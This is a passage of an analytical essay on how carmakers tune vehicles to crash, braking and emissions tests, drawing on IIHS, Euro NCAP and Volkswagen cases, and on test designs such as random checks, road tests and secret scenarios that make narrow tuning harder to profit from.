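Crash tests are a clear example because a tester can hit either front corner of a car. In 2012, IIHS began driving cars at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that overlaps only 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side. This "small overlap" test imitates a crash in which a car's front corner hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle. Such a crash bypasses the main front structure of most cars. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

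For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only one performed well enough for a good rating there. A table in *Small overlap gap* also compares intrusion, how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space around the occupant.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Structure compared with the driver's side |
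|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion |

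The RAV4's door opened during the crash, which could have thrown a real passenger out. The Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off completely.

Not every lower rating was a sign of one-sided design. The Encore missed a good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags, although the structure held up equally well on both sides. The differences in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests. Cars are also slightly asymmetrical, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's footwell.

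The remaining four cars had a large structural difference between the two sides. In the RAV4 and the Rogue, engineers could see it after removing the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides, but IIHS thought their makers had probably used thicker or different material on the driver's side only.

The best evidence that testing caused the difference comes from an older test, called "moderate overlap", in which the barrier overlaps 40% of the car's width. When IIHS ran this test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, the results were close to those on the driver's side, and both cars would have earned a good rating. Many makers sell the same models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run this kind of crash on the right side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it had always used the left side, so nobody had tested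 the RAV4's passenger side in the kind of crash where it did badly. This evidence is persuasive, although it rests on single crashes of a few cars.

It would still be unfair to call the makers cheats. David Zuby, then chief research officer of IIHS, said the institute had encouraged them to begin with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Starting there made sense because the passenger seat, unlike the driver's, is often empty. But it delayed improvements for passengers, and more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

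IIHS later added a passenger-side rating. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023) reports that virtually every vehicle IIHS was then testing earned a good rating on both sides. Carmakers could evidently protect both the driver and the front passenger, and they did so once the rating covered both.

### Cones, parked cars and emergency braking

Narrow tuning is harder to find in software because there is no physical structure to inspect. Euro NCAP looked for it by making small changes to its tests of driver assistance. It calls each change a robustness layer. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes the early research, which included a comparison of four cars.

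In one standard test, an adult dummy crosses the road from the far side. In another, the car approaches a stationary vehicle. The researchers repeated these tests with changes such as the following:

- **Surroundings:** a speed bump, a parked car, an object beside the road or a row of traffic cones.
- **Pedestrian:** a high-visibility jacket, a dark dress, legs that do not move, or a second person alongside.
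- **View:** a stationary cyclist partly hiding the pedestrian.
- **Target vehicle:** a turn of 45, 135 or 180 degrees.
- **Steering:** a gentle weave that moves the test car about 0.2 or 0.4 metres off its path.

Some cars with high scores in the standard tests intervened far less effectively after a minor change, such as placing traffic cones along the road, adding a parked car to a simple test with a crossing cyclist, or slightly changing the angle of the target vehicle. But when the researchers varied only the speeds and the point of impact, most cars still performed well unless they had very little time to react.

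Euro NCAP's research was exploratory, and Palao and colleagues graded each car only by whether a change affected none, fewer than half, more than half or all of its runs. The study therefore shows that the problem exists but not how common it is among cars on sale. It is also unclear which changes matter most. Palao and colleagues found that changes to the target's speed, path or starting position more often had a large effect than changes to its appearance or surroundings. But a Swedish project that helped to design the new pedestrian tests concluded that the surroundings had the highest impact, according to Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*.

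Objects such as cones and posts are common at real crash scenes. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, call today's physical rating tests "greatly simplified and idealized". They examined 140 cases, most of them from Germany and Sweden, in which a car hit a pedestrian who was crossing its path. In 124 of them (89%), the scene contained posts, fences, bins or similar objects. In 67 (48%), something had blocked the view just before the crash, often a stopped or parked vehicle. The researchers didn't choose the cases at random, so these percentages don't apply to all crashes. Still, a test on an empty track resembles only a small part of what happens on the road.

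A car may do worse in a changed test because the new test is harder, not because the car was tuned to the original. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, tested whether such changes made detection harder for two typical sensors, a camera and a radar, using other vehicles as targets. The camera did much worse at night. It also detected turned targets less often at 100 to 150 metres and misjudged the distance to closer ones. The radar was barely affected. Clutter did not significantly affect what the camera detected.

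A turned target may therefore cause trouble partly because it is hard to recognise on camera, but this explains the trouble with clutter less convincingly. The comparison is rough because the four cars in Euro NCAP's research may have had different sensors and some of the tests involved pedestrians.

Perez and colleagues also concluded that makers could meet most of the new requirements by recalibrating their control software. Recalibration is usually a one-time development cost, while a better sensor adds to the cost of every car. If that conclusion is right, many cars could have handled these variations already, but their makers had too little reason to recalibrate them. Because recalibration is cheap, however, a maker can also use it to tune a car just as narrowly to the new variations.

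Adriano Palao, who manages Euro NCAP's technical work on driver assistance, went further in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*. He said the research had led Euro NCAP to understand that some makers were tuning their systems for its tests and not for real driving, while others took a consistent and thorough approach. He did not name any makers. His judgement deserves weight because he has seen the detailed results, but he had to infer the engineers' intentions from how the cars behaved.

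Michiel van Ratingen, the head of Euro NCAP, says in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* (Smy) that people whose job is to deliver five stars will optimise the car for five stars. He calls this the downside of his own programme.

### Pedestrians at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads, according to Auto Service World. Most fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night.

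The gap between day and night doesn't prove that makers tuned their cars for daytime tests, because darkness also makes the task harder for a camera. A comparison between cars is better evidence. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models at 40 km/h, with a dummy crossing the road in different clothes and under different street lighting. Zino (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. The Forester's result shows that a car sold that year could do the task, so the other two makers had either not tried hard enough or not succeeded.

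The CR-V and the CX-5 didn't slow down at all when the dummy wore reflective clothing, which people wear so that drivers will notice them. A test that always used a dummy in plain clothes would not have revealed this.

IIHS now gives more weight to performance at night, and Auto Service World says that makers are working on the problem in response. In tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, the systems avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. Cameras and software also improved over those six years, so the ratings can't explain all of the improvement. But the change fits the model, in which makers put more work into a task once somebody measures it.

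### Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions

A product can also behave differently during a test than in normal use, which makes the result misleading even about the situation tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The project was small, with an award of about $69,000. ICCT had asked for models certified to a strict American limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful air pollutants. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to slides about the project (Thiruvengadam, 2019). ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that the researchers used portable equipment on several routes in California. They also drove one car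 nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit on the road, and the other 5 to 20 times. Wikimedia Commons' *VW NOx emissions WVU* identifies the first as the Jetta and the second as the Passat, and gives the limit as 0.043 grams per kilometre. The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 0.6 to 1.5 grams per kilometre.

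In 2015, investigators discovered that Volkswagen's diesels had an illegal "defeat device", the legal term for a feature that weakens a car's emission controls outside the test. ICCT's *Real-world versus type-approval NOx and CO2 emissions from diesel cars in Europe* (2017) puts the number of affected vehicles in the United States at 590,000.

A large gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove this kind of cheating. ICCT (2015) wrote that every maker of diesel cars had met the European limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre in the laboratory, although the cars' emissions on the road were widely known to be much higher. A car may face steeper hills, colder air or harder acceleration on the road than in the laboratory. Its engineers may also have tuned the engine narrowly, for the speeds in the official test, without making the car respond to the test itself.

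The British government separated some of these explanations by having cars follow the official test's speeds on a track. Its *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* also reports a large gap between laboratory and track emissions. Harder driving could not explain that gap, because the speeds were the same, but differences such as temperature still might. To show that a car responds to the test itself, investigators have to repeat the same drive under the same conditions and change only the features that could reveal the test.

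Self-driving software could learn to respond to features of a test without anyone intending it to. On a test track, the road is often empty, and the pedestrian is a foam dummy on a low platform. A robot may drive the other car along the same path every time. If a developer trains the software on many recordings of such tests, it may learn to brake for the platform as well as for the dummy. It would then do better on the track than in the street. A tester could check for this by hiding the platform, changing the dummy or adding ordinary traffic.

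A car can also fail a test when it would have braked in the same situation on the road. Perez and colleagues did not test changes to the target's appearance, because sensors are trained on real people and vehicles and might not recognise an altered dummy, even if they would recognise a real person dressed the same way.

### Influencing what is tested

A developer can also get a better result without changing the car, by influencing the conditions, the simulator or the score.

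A developer can raise an ADS's score without changing the software by claiming a narrower ODD. Suppose an ADS avoids 90% of possible crashes on dry roads and 50% in rain, and 20% of the dangerous situations occur in rain. Overall, it avoids 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. Excluding rain from the ODD raises the figure to 90%. This makes the car safer if it refuses to drive in rain, but much less so if it carries on when a shower starts halfway through a trip. A tester should therefore also check what the car does at the edge of its ODD.

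Suppose the rules accept any simulator whose braking is within 10% of the real car's. In the cut-in example, a developer could then choose the most favourable simulator allowed, with braking of 6.6 m/s² instead of 6. This would move the boundary from 15.8 to about 15.1 metres, so the car would pass some tests that it would fail on the road.

Rules are beginning to create this opportunity for driver assistance. Driving Vision News' *DVN AEB AD Safety Assessment Workshop* (2026) reports that China's regulation on automatic emergency braking will allow simulation for up to 67% of the test cases if the maker shows that the simulation is accurate. The simulation company Ansys says its tools are 97% accurate. That single figure is not very reassuring, because the errors may be concentrated in the most dangerous cases.

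Euro NCAP relies mainly on carmakers' own data for conditions such as rain and low sun, and Palao and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the programme is not fully independent.

A car can avoid failing a test by never attempting the manoeuvre, as Autoware did with lane changes. Nobody designed Autoware that way to pass tests, but a developer who did design a car that way would benefit if the score counted only collisions.

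The evidence that developers of driverless cars have used any of these routes is thin.

| Route | Best evidence | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tuning | One-sided crash structures, fragile emergency braking | Seen in research software on benchmarks, but no documented case in a robotaxi |
| Different behaviour under test | Volkswagen's diesels | Possible, but no documented case |
| A convenient ODD | None for the sake of a test | Waymo has narrowed its ODD, but in response to safety defects |
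| A favourable simulator | None | Possible, but no documented case |
| A favourable score | Planners that gained points without driving any differently | Seen in research software only |

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that robotaxi developers don't design their cars just to pass tests. Outsiders discovered the SUVs strengthened on only one side and Volkswagen's excess emissions by buying or borrowing cars and testing them in ways the makers hadn't expected. Nobody can buy a Waymo robotaxi and crash it into a barrier, and Waymo writes most of its own tests. But its cars drive millions of miles a week on public roads, where a car that was good only at tests would soon crash. Their low rate of injury crashes is good evidence that Waymo isn't designing only for tests on a large scale.

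### When designing to the test saves lives

The main defence of safety ratings is that testers want makers to design to a good test. IIHS introduced its small overlap test because people were still dying in small overlap crashes, although almost every new car did well in the older test. Only about 10% of the first cars tested earned a good rating, and 40% were rated poor. Even if makers then strengthened their cars only to improve their ratings, the people inside were better protected.

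Eleven years later, IIHS checked whether this had happened in real crashes. It calculated driver deaths per frontal crash from 2012 to 2020 for each driver-side rating, adjusting for vehicle type and weight and for differences between drivers.

| Driver-side rating | Risk of the driver's death, compared with a poor rating |
|---|---|
| Good | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 5% lower |

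The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger. American crash databases don't identify these crashes, so IIHS had to include all frontal crashes. In 2012, it estimated that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good moderate overlap ratings. If that share applied here and the whole benefit came from small overlap crashes, the risk of death in them would have fallen by about half (12 / 25 = 48%).

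Some of the difference may have other causes. Cars rated good were probably newer on average, and newer cars may also have better airbags or brake automatically before impact. The results also suggest that the last step in the rating matters less than the earlier ones, since a car rated good was only one percentage point safer than one rated acceptable, a difference that could easily be chance. A maker that spends heavily to move from acceptable to good may therefore improve its sales more than its customers' safety.

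This kind of test does well in the earlier formula because w is large: a quarter of serious frontal crashes, compared with 4% in the example. Even the RAV4's one-sided structure protected drivers, and there is no sign that it made passengers less safe than before. The drawbacks were that Toyota didn't do the same work on the passenger side and that buyers believed a good rating applied to the whole car.

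This defence doesn't apply to Volkswagen, whose cars met the emissions limit in the laboratory but not on the road, so the public got little of the benefit the limit was supposed to bring. The defence is also weaker for driving software than for crash structures. A stronger door pillar helps in many kinds of crash at that corner, whatever the car hits, whereas software that brakes for a dummy on an empty track may not brake for the same dummy beside a row of cones.

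### Telling narrow tuning from real improvement

A tester can estimate the carry-over by comparing old and new versions of a car in both the standard test and altered tests that the maker did not expect. Suppose two makers update their cars after a rating programme publishes a test. The hypothetical figures below are the shares of collisions that each car avoids.

| | Standard test | Altered tests | Carry-over |
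|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 60% → 95% | 50% → 55% | 5 / 35 = 0.14 |
| Second car | 60% → 90% | 50% → 78% | 28 / 30 = 0.93 |

The first car comes out ahead in the standard test, but nearly all of its improvement disappears when the test changes. The second car has improved almost as much in the altered tests as in the standard one. Both old versions scored 10 points lower in the altered tests, which suggests those tests are harder. A tester who looked only at the new version of the second car would find a 12-point gap between the standard and altered tests and might wrongly blame narrow tuning for all of it.

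If no older version is available, the tester can alter the test in a way that doesn't change its difficulty. IIHS's passenger-side test is close to ideal, because a mirror image of the same crash should be about equally hard to survive. For driving software, a tester could mirror the whole scene, so that a pedestrian crosses from the opposite side, or replace one parked car with another of the same size. A large drop in performance after such a change is much harder to excuse than a drop in fog.

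It is also useful to compare a result with one from an existing test. The RAV4's good result in the moderate overlap test showed that Toyota could protect the passenger's side, so its poor result in the small overlap test was probably a choice. Similarly, the Forester's success at night shows that the other two cars' failures were avoidable.

Inspecting the design is of limited help. Two of the four SUVs with large differences looked symmetrical even without their bumper covers. Software is even harder to inspect, because a network with millions of learned numbers contains no line of code that refers to a particular test.

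These comparisons don't show what the engineers intended. Toyota's engineers may have been following IIHS's advice, short of time, or thinking only of the rating, and the passenger's side would have been just as weak in each case. Intent matters to a court deciding whether a maker broke the law, but it is more useful for a buyer, or a regulator deciding whether a car is safe enough, to know how much of the improvement remains outside the test.

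The most direct evidence is whether fewer people are hurt on real roads, as in IIHS's study of driver deaths, but it takes a long time to collect. IIHS began the small overlap test in 2012 and published the study in 2023, by which time carmakers had replaced most of the designs it first tested. Driving software can change several times a year, so a tester who waits for crash records will usually be judging a version that is no longer on the road.

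## Test designs that are harder to exploit

Testers who can't wait for crash records can design tests that give makers less reason to tune their cars narrowly to pass. Such tuning helps a maker only if the maker knows which situations will be tested and can improve the car in those without improving it in others. Testers can make this harder by widening the range of conditions, choosing among them at random, keeping some secret, replacing old tests, or testing on public roads. These measures all cost money or make it less certain that two cars faced the same test.

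### Testing a random side

IIHS used one of the simplest designs in its roof strength test, which ran from 2009 to 2022. For most cars, engineers chose at random which side of the roof to test, according to IIHS's *Roof Strength Test Protocol* (2022). If a roof looked asymmetrical, they tested the side they expected to be weaker. A machine then pressed an angled metal plate onto that side and measured the force needed to crush it by five inches.

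If a maker strengthened only the driver's side of the roof, choosing the tested side at random would expose this half the time at no extra cost. The rule about asymmetrical roofs would expose it every time if engineers could see the difference. Mays reports in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that IIHS spokesman Russ Rader said the random choice ensures makers reinforce both sides. Rader gave no measurements, but the one-sided SUVs in the small overlap test support his reasoning.

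If a crash test covers only one side of a car and engineers cannot see a difference between the sides, the rating depends on luck, and a result from the stronger side misleads buyers. IIHS also considered choosing the side at random for its small overlap test, but in 2017 it began rating the passenger's side separately. This requires a second crash but gives buyers a result for both front seats.

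### Replacing a test that every car passes

IIHS dropped the roof test because nearly every car was earning a good rating, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. By then, a federal standard required similar roof strength, so carmakers could not save money by weakening their roofs.

More often, IIHS replaces a test with a harder one. When it began side crash tests in 2003, only about one car in five earned a good rating. Eventually nearly all did, but thousands of people a year were still dying in side crashes. Most fatal side crashes in well-rated cars were more severe than the test. So in 2021, IIHS raised the weight of the moving barrier from 3,300 to 4,200 pounds and its speed from 31 to 37 mph, which increased the energy of the crash by 82%. The new barrier also bends around the pillar between the doors, as a real SUV does, and can push the doors inwards even if the pillar is strong.

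Replacing a test makes old and new ratings hard to compare, and carmakers need time to redesign their cars. The first side crash test stayed in use for 18 years, which may be acceptable for steel structures. Carmakers can retune braking software much faster, so a software test needs to be replaced often or varied from the start.

### Moving the emissions test onto the road

European regulators changed emissions testing more radically, by adding a test on public roads. According to *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, new car models have had to pass this test since September 2017, as well as an improved laboratory test. The car carries portable measuring equipment on a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns and countryside and on motorways. Traffic and hills vary from drive to drive, so engineers can't tune the engine to one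 fixed sequence of speeds.

The legal limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars stayed at 80 milligrams per kilometre. Regulators at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times that amount, or 168 milligrams, on the road, and later reduced the allowance to 1.43 times and then 1.1 times the limit. A stricter limit therefore could not have caused any large fall in emissions.

In *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025) followed cars on Slovenian roads and sampled their exhaust. Median nitrogen oxide emissions were 86% lower for diesel cars approved under the road test than for the generation just before it. The laboratory limit had already fallen from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre between 2000 and 2014, but when the researchers measured cars in 2017, they found no significant matching fall in the median.

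Two other sets of measurements support this result. The Joint Research Centre tested 117 cars on the road. Most of the diesels from before the change emitted far more than the limit, some several grams per kilometre, while all of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limits. Yang, Rushton and Tate, in *Detected or not?*, analysed 359,502 roadside measurements from 2021 to 2023. The newest diesels in good working order emitted so little that some instruments could barely distinguish the readings from zero. These cars were measured in ordinary traffic, so software that recognises official tests could not easily have produced these low readings.

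The road test probably doesn't deserve all the credit, because regulators also improved the laboratory test and strengthened checks on cars already in use. But Farren (2025), in *Highly disaggregated particulate and gaseous vehicle emission factors and ambient concentration*, says the road test greatly sped up the use of advanced exhaust treatment, which makers needed to meet the limit in a wider range of conditions. A retrospective by TU Dresden (2025) also credits the road test with finally bringing diesel emissions into line.

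Even an on-road emissions test covers a limited range of conditions, such as temperatures from −7 to 35 °C. The Joint Research Centre found relatively high nitrogen oxide emissions at high altitude, and much higher carbon monoxide emissions from some petrol cars under heavy load, when the engine burns extra fuel to protect itself. The European Union's Euro 7 rules, which have applied to new types of car since 29 November 2026, restrict emission-control strategies that operate just outside the test conditions. However, the *Euro 7 FAQ* from Britain's vehicle approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says that makers may still be able to justify some of these strategies on technical grounds.

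Road tests work well for emissions because a car produces exhaust all the time, but emergencies are much rarer. A 90-minute drive at an average of 30 mph covers 45 miles. At the human benchmark rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of an injury crash on that drive is about 1 in 6,000. A road drive can reveal needless braking or poor lane keeping, but a rating programme has to stage emergencies to test collision avoidance.

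### From four cases to 77

Euro NCAP redesigned its track tests in 2026, after the research with traffic cones and turned targets. In one of them, the test car follows another car, which brakes. The old version had four cases, which combined two following distances with two strengths of braking. All four used the same pair of speeds and the same impact location, which is the part of the test car's front that would hit the other car if nobody reacted. According to Palao and colleagues, the new version has 11 combinations of speeds and seven impact locations. That makes up to 77 combinations, which Euro NCAP calls grid cells.

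Most of the cells belong to the standard range, which covers basic performance. The extended range adds harder cases, such as higher speeds or a collision at the very edge of the car. Robustness layers add small changes to cells in the standard range. The standard range is worth about 80% of the points, and the extended range and the robustness layers are worth about 10% each. A car can earn robustness points in a scenario only if it earns at least half of that scenario's standard-range points.

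Widening the range helps even if makers tune their cars only to the test. In the earlier example with 100 situations, a maker who perfects only the tested ones would avoid 76% of crashes if 40 were tested, compared with 61.6% if four were. However, in all 77 cells the test car approaches the same kind of dummy car on a dry track, so they are not 77 different situations in the sense of that example. A maker can still cover them all without preparing for rain or an unusual trailer.

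### How the laboratory checks a prediction

Crashing or braking in every cell would take too long, so Euro NCAP asks the maker to predict the results and checks a few of them. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets out the procedure. For the scenario in which the car in front brakes, it works as follows:

1. **Prediction.** The maker predicts a colour for every cell, from green, which means no collision, to red, which earns nothing. It can base the predictions on simulation or simply state them without evidence.
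2. **Random cells.** Euro NCAP draws three cells from the standard range and two from the extended range, leaving out any that the maker predicted would be red.
3. **Random layer.** It also draws one robustness layer from those that the maker says the car can handle and that a laboratory can test on a track. The car in front may brake harder or more gently by 2 m/s², or the following distance may change by half a second. In another layer, a human takes over the steering from a robot four seconds before the expected collision.
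4. **Test.** The laboratory runs the three standard-range checks with that layer. If the car does worse than it should, the layer fails, and the laboratory repeats the check without it. It also leaves the layer out of the remaining checks.
5. **Second chance.** If the car misses a prediction without a layer, the maker can pay for two more runs. The car must pass both.

If a layer makes the test harder, such as by having the car in front brake more strongly, the test car only needs a result better than red. If the car in front brakes more gently, the test car must do at least as well as predicted. This avoids penalising a car just because the altered test is harder.

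If a layer fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as pedestrians, it counts as failing in every scenario with that kind of road user. A maker can therefore lose points for a weakness even in scenarios where the laboratory didn't find it.

### The power of spot checks

Let f be the share of a maker's predictions that are false. One random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

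1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Random checks | 5% of predictions false | 10% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 66% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 29 | 77% | 95% | More than 99.9% |

Three checks in one scenario are good at catching widespread exaggeration but usually miss false predictions when there are only a few. But the laboratory tests many scenarios, and a car with claims in every frontal scenario would face about 80 standard-range checks on the track. If 10% of the predictions in each scenario were false, the car would almost certainly fail at least one check. If the maker exaggerated in only one scenario, just three of those checks could reveal it.

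The formula also assumes that a false prediction always fails when the laboratory tests it. In practice, results vary between runs, so Euro NCAP allows the extra runs and a tolerance of 2 km/h in the impact speed. A car that achieves the predicted result in 90% of runs passes a check without a layer 98% of the time. A car that achieves it in only half of its runs still passes 62.5% of the time. The extra runs protect honest makers from bad luck, but they also let some unreliable predictions pass.

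### What a false prediction costs the maker

Whether a carmaker gains by exaggerating its predicted scores depends on the penalty as well as the chance of being caught. Euro NCAP multiplies the carmaker's predicted standard-range score for a scenario by a percentage based on the checks. With three checks, the percentages are as follows.

| Checks passed | Predictions from simulation | Predictions without evidence |
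|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a car avoids the collision in 90% of the cells and earns nothing in the other 10%. An honest maker predicts this, passes every check and receives 90% of the points. A dishonest maker predicts green everywhere. Each check then has a 10% chance of failing, and the expected percentage depends on the type of prediction:

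- **From simulation:** the penalty is proportional to the failures, so the expected score is 1 − f, or 90%.
- **Without evidence:** the expected score is (1 − f)³ + 3f(1 − f)² × 2/3, which simplifies to (1 − f)(1 − f²), or 89.1%.

On average, a dishonest maker loses nothing with simulated predictions and less than one point without evidence. The main deterrents are the risk of an unusually bad result and damage to the maker's reputation. Euro NCAP also applies the harsher column if simulated predictions fail separate accuracy criteria.

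The penalty works better against small exaggerations. A yellow cell, in which the car slows down a lot but still hits the target gently, earns 75% of the points. If the 10% of cells in the example were yellow, honest predictions would earn 97.5%. Calling them green would reduce the expected score to about 90%. The maker would gain little from each false prediction but would lose at least a third of the scenario's standard-range points if the laboratory caught one.

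Euro NCAP could deter exaggeration more strongly by giving no points for a scenario after a single failure. In the first example, the dishonest maker's expected score would fall to 73%. But if each honest prediction had a 3% chance of failing through bad luck, an honest maker would lose all its points in about 9% of scenarios. Harsh penalties are therefore fair only if the tests are very repeatable.

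### When makers know what is coming

This works only if the maker can't predict which cells Euro NCAP will draw. A maker that knew the three cells in advance could make the car perform well in those and claim anything about the others. The chance of catching a false prediction would then be zero, however harsh the penalty. Euro NCAP therefore has to draw the cells after it receives the predictions, using a method that outsiders can't guess.

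Carmakers can predict some of the cases that routine track tests will leave out. Moving targets can't safely reach every speed, so laboratories normally omit cases in which the car in front travels faster than 100 km/h, and they omit all head-on collisions. Euro NCAP calls these corner cases. It selects some at random and asks the carmaker for evidence from simulation or the carmaker's own track tests. It can still test any of them physically, but carmakers know this is unlikely.

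Even a perfectly random draw tests only the conditions in the published grid. A maker that tunes a car to all 77 cells and nothing else will make accurate predictions and pass every check. Spot checks make it practical to hold makers to a long list of conditions, but the list has to resemble real driving.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists nine specific layouts of roadside clutter for tests in which an adult pedestrian crosses from the near side. In one, a street-light pole 23 centimetres thick stands 2.5 metres from the centre of the car's path and 1 to 1.5 metres before the pedestrian's path. Others use a litter bin, two parked bicycles, four bollards or a second pedestrian who stands still. A maker can build all nine on its own track. Tuning a car to these layouts is better than tuning it to an empty track, but the car may still fail beside a hedge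 or a row of cones.

Laboratories don't routinely test the clutter, or darkness in scenarios normally run by day. Instead, the maker usually supplies data from real driving to show that the system works in these conditions, and Euro NCAP can order a track test. For rain, fog, dirty sensors and low sun, the protocol requires only the maker's data. In the braking scenario, nine layers count towards the score, but laboratories routinely test only three.

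This is the protocol's most serious weakness, because cones and parked cars were among the changes that had exposed fragile braking. Each layer is also worth only about 1% of the score for that scenario, since 10% of the points are divided among nine layers. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car can get a moderate to good overall rating with limited robustness. They call the reliance on makers' data transitional and expect later versions to give robustness more weight.

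### Repeatability and track time

Tests leave out rain and fog partly because a laboratory can't repeat them exactly. In a standard pedestrian test, the car must stay within 5 centimetres of its planned path and the dummy within 0.2 km/h of its set speed. Without such tight limits, a difference between two cars' results might come from the test instead of the cars. Each added variation needs its own limits, and Euro NCAP dropped some of the variations from its early research because laboratories couldn't reproduce them well enough.

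Variation also takes up track time. AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,200 driver-assistance test variations, up from about 600 in the previous version. It says a scenario that once needed a handful of runs can now need dozens, and that track capacity has become a bigger problem for many makers than understanding the rules. AB Dynamics sells test equipment and benefits from the demand, but its claim is plausible. Random checks spare the laboratory most of this work, since five checks replace up to 77 in the braking scenario, but the maker still has to know how the car performs in all of them.

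### Secret scenarios and the case for predictable rules

Undisclosed scenarios would prevent makers from preparing for the specific situations in a test. They work like the held-out tests that developers use, except that an outside body keeps them secret. Makers also could not prepare for IIHS's first passenger-side crash tests, because they had not expected them.

Makers have good reasons to want published rules instead. They choose sensors and structures years before a car goes on sale, and they can't design for a requirement they don't know about. They also need to reproduce a failure to repair or dispute it. If two cars face different secret scenarios, the one with the easier scenario may get the better rating. Published tests can also direct work towards a known danger, as the small overlap test did. Palao and colleagues defend introducing robustness gradually between 2026 and 2029 because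 it gives the industry a clear and predictable roadmap. Makers also took part in the working group that spent three years developing the new tests.

These arguments are strongest for hardware. A maker needs to know early that its car must detect pedestrians at night, because this may require a different sensor, but it doesn't need to know how thick the pole beside the pedestrian will be. Euro NCAP could publish the kinds of object, the range of distances and the standard for passing, but choose the exact layout only on the day of the test.

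A secret scenario, however, loses much of its value once used, because makers can then prepare for it, and a leak beforehand would give one maker an unfair advantage. The laboratory could limit these problems by recording the layout precisely, testing every car in a group with it, and publishing it afterwards. Makers could then repeat the test and challenge the result, while the laboratory prepared a new layout for the next group.

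## What an independent tester can learn from a few tests

Euro NCAP may run about 80 track checks on a single car. Many other independent testers, such as magazines, universities and campaign groups, have a car for a few days and can fit in a few dozen runs. That is enough to expose a serious weakness, but not to show that failures are rare.

### Failures and passes

A tester can disprove a claim with a single failure. For example, if a maker says that its car always stops for a child who steps out from behind a parked van, the tester needs only one valid run in which the car hits a dummy. The run is valid if it took place in the conditions the claim covers, the system was on and undamaged, and the car could have avoided the collision.

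A more careful maker might claim that the car fails in at most 1% of such situations. A car that fails in exactly 1% of them would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 randomly drawn scenarios, so one failure is weak evidence against the claim. Its chance of failing two or more times would be less than 4%, so two failures would be a good reason to reject the claim.

A tester learns less from a pass than from a failure. If the car passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence limit p on its failure rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, just as for miles without a crash. The last column of the table below gives the limit if the car fails once.

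| Randomly drawn scenarios | Upper limit after no failures | Upper limit after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Thirty passes rule out a car that fails in one scenario out of five, but not one that fails in one out of twelve. These limits on the failure rate apply only to the list or ranges from which the tester drew the scenarios, and they are not crash rates in traffic.

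Hand-picked scenarios can't provide such a rate, because the result depends on which ones the tester chose. They are often better for finding failures, though, since a tester can go straight to the situations that look hardest. *A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology* (O'Malley, 2023) proposes one set of scenarios that is the same for every car with the same ODD and abilities, so that testers can compare cars, and a second set that is partly random, so that developers can't prepare for it. The second set also helps because two cars with slightly different software may fail in quite different situations.

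### Why one run is not enough

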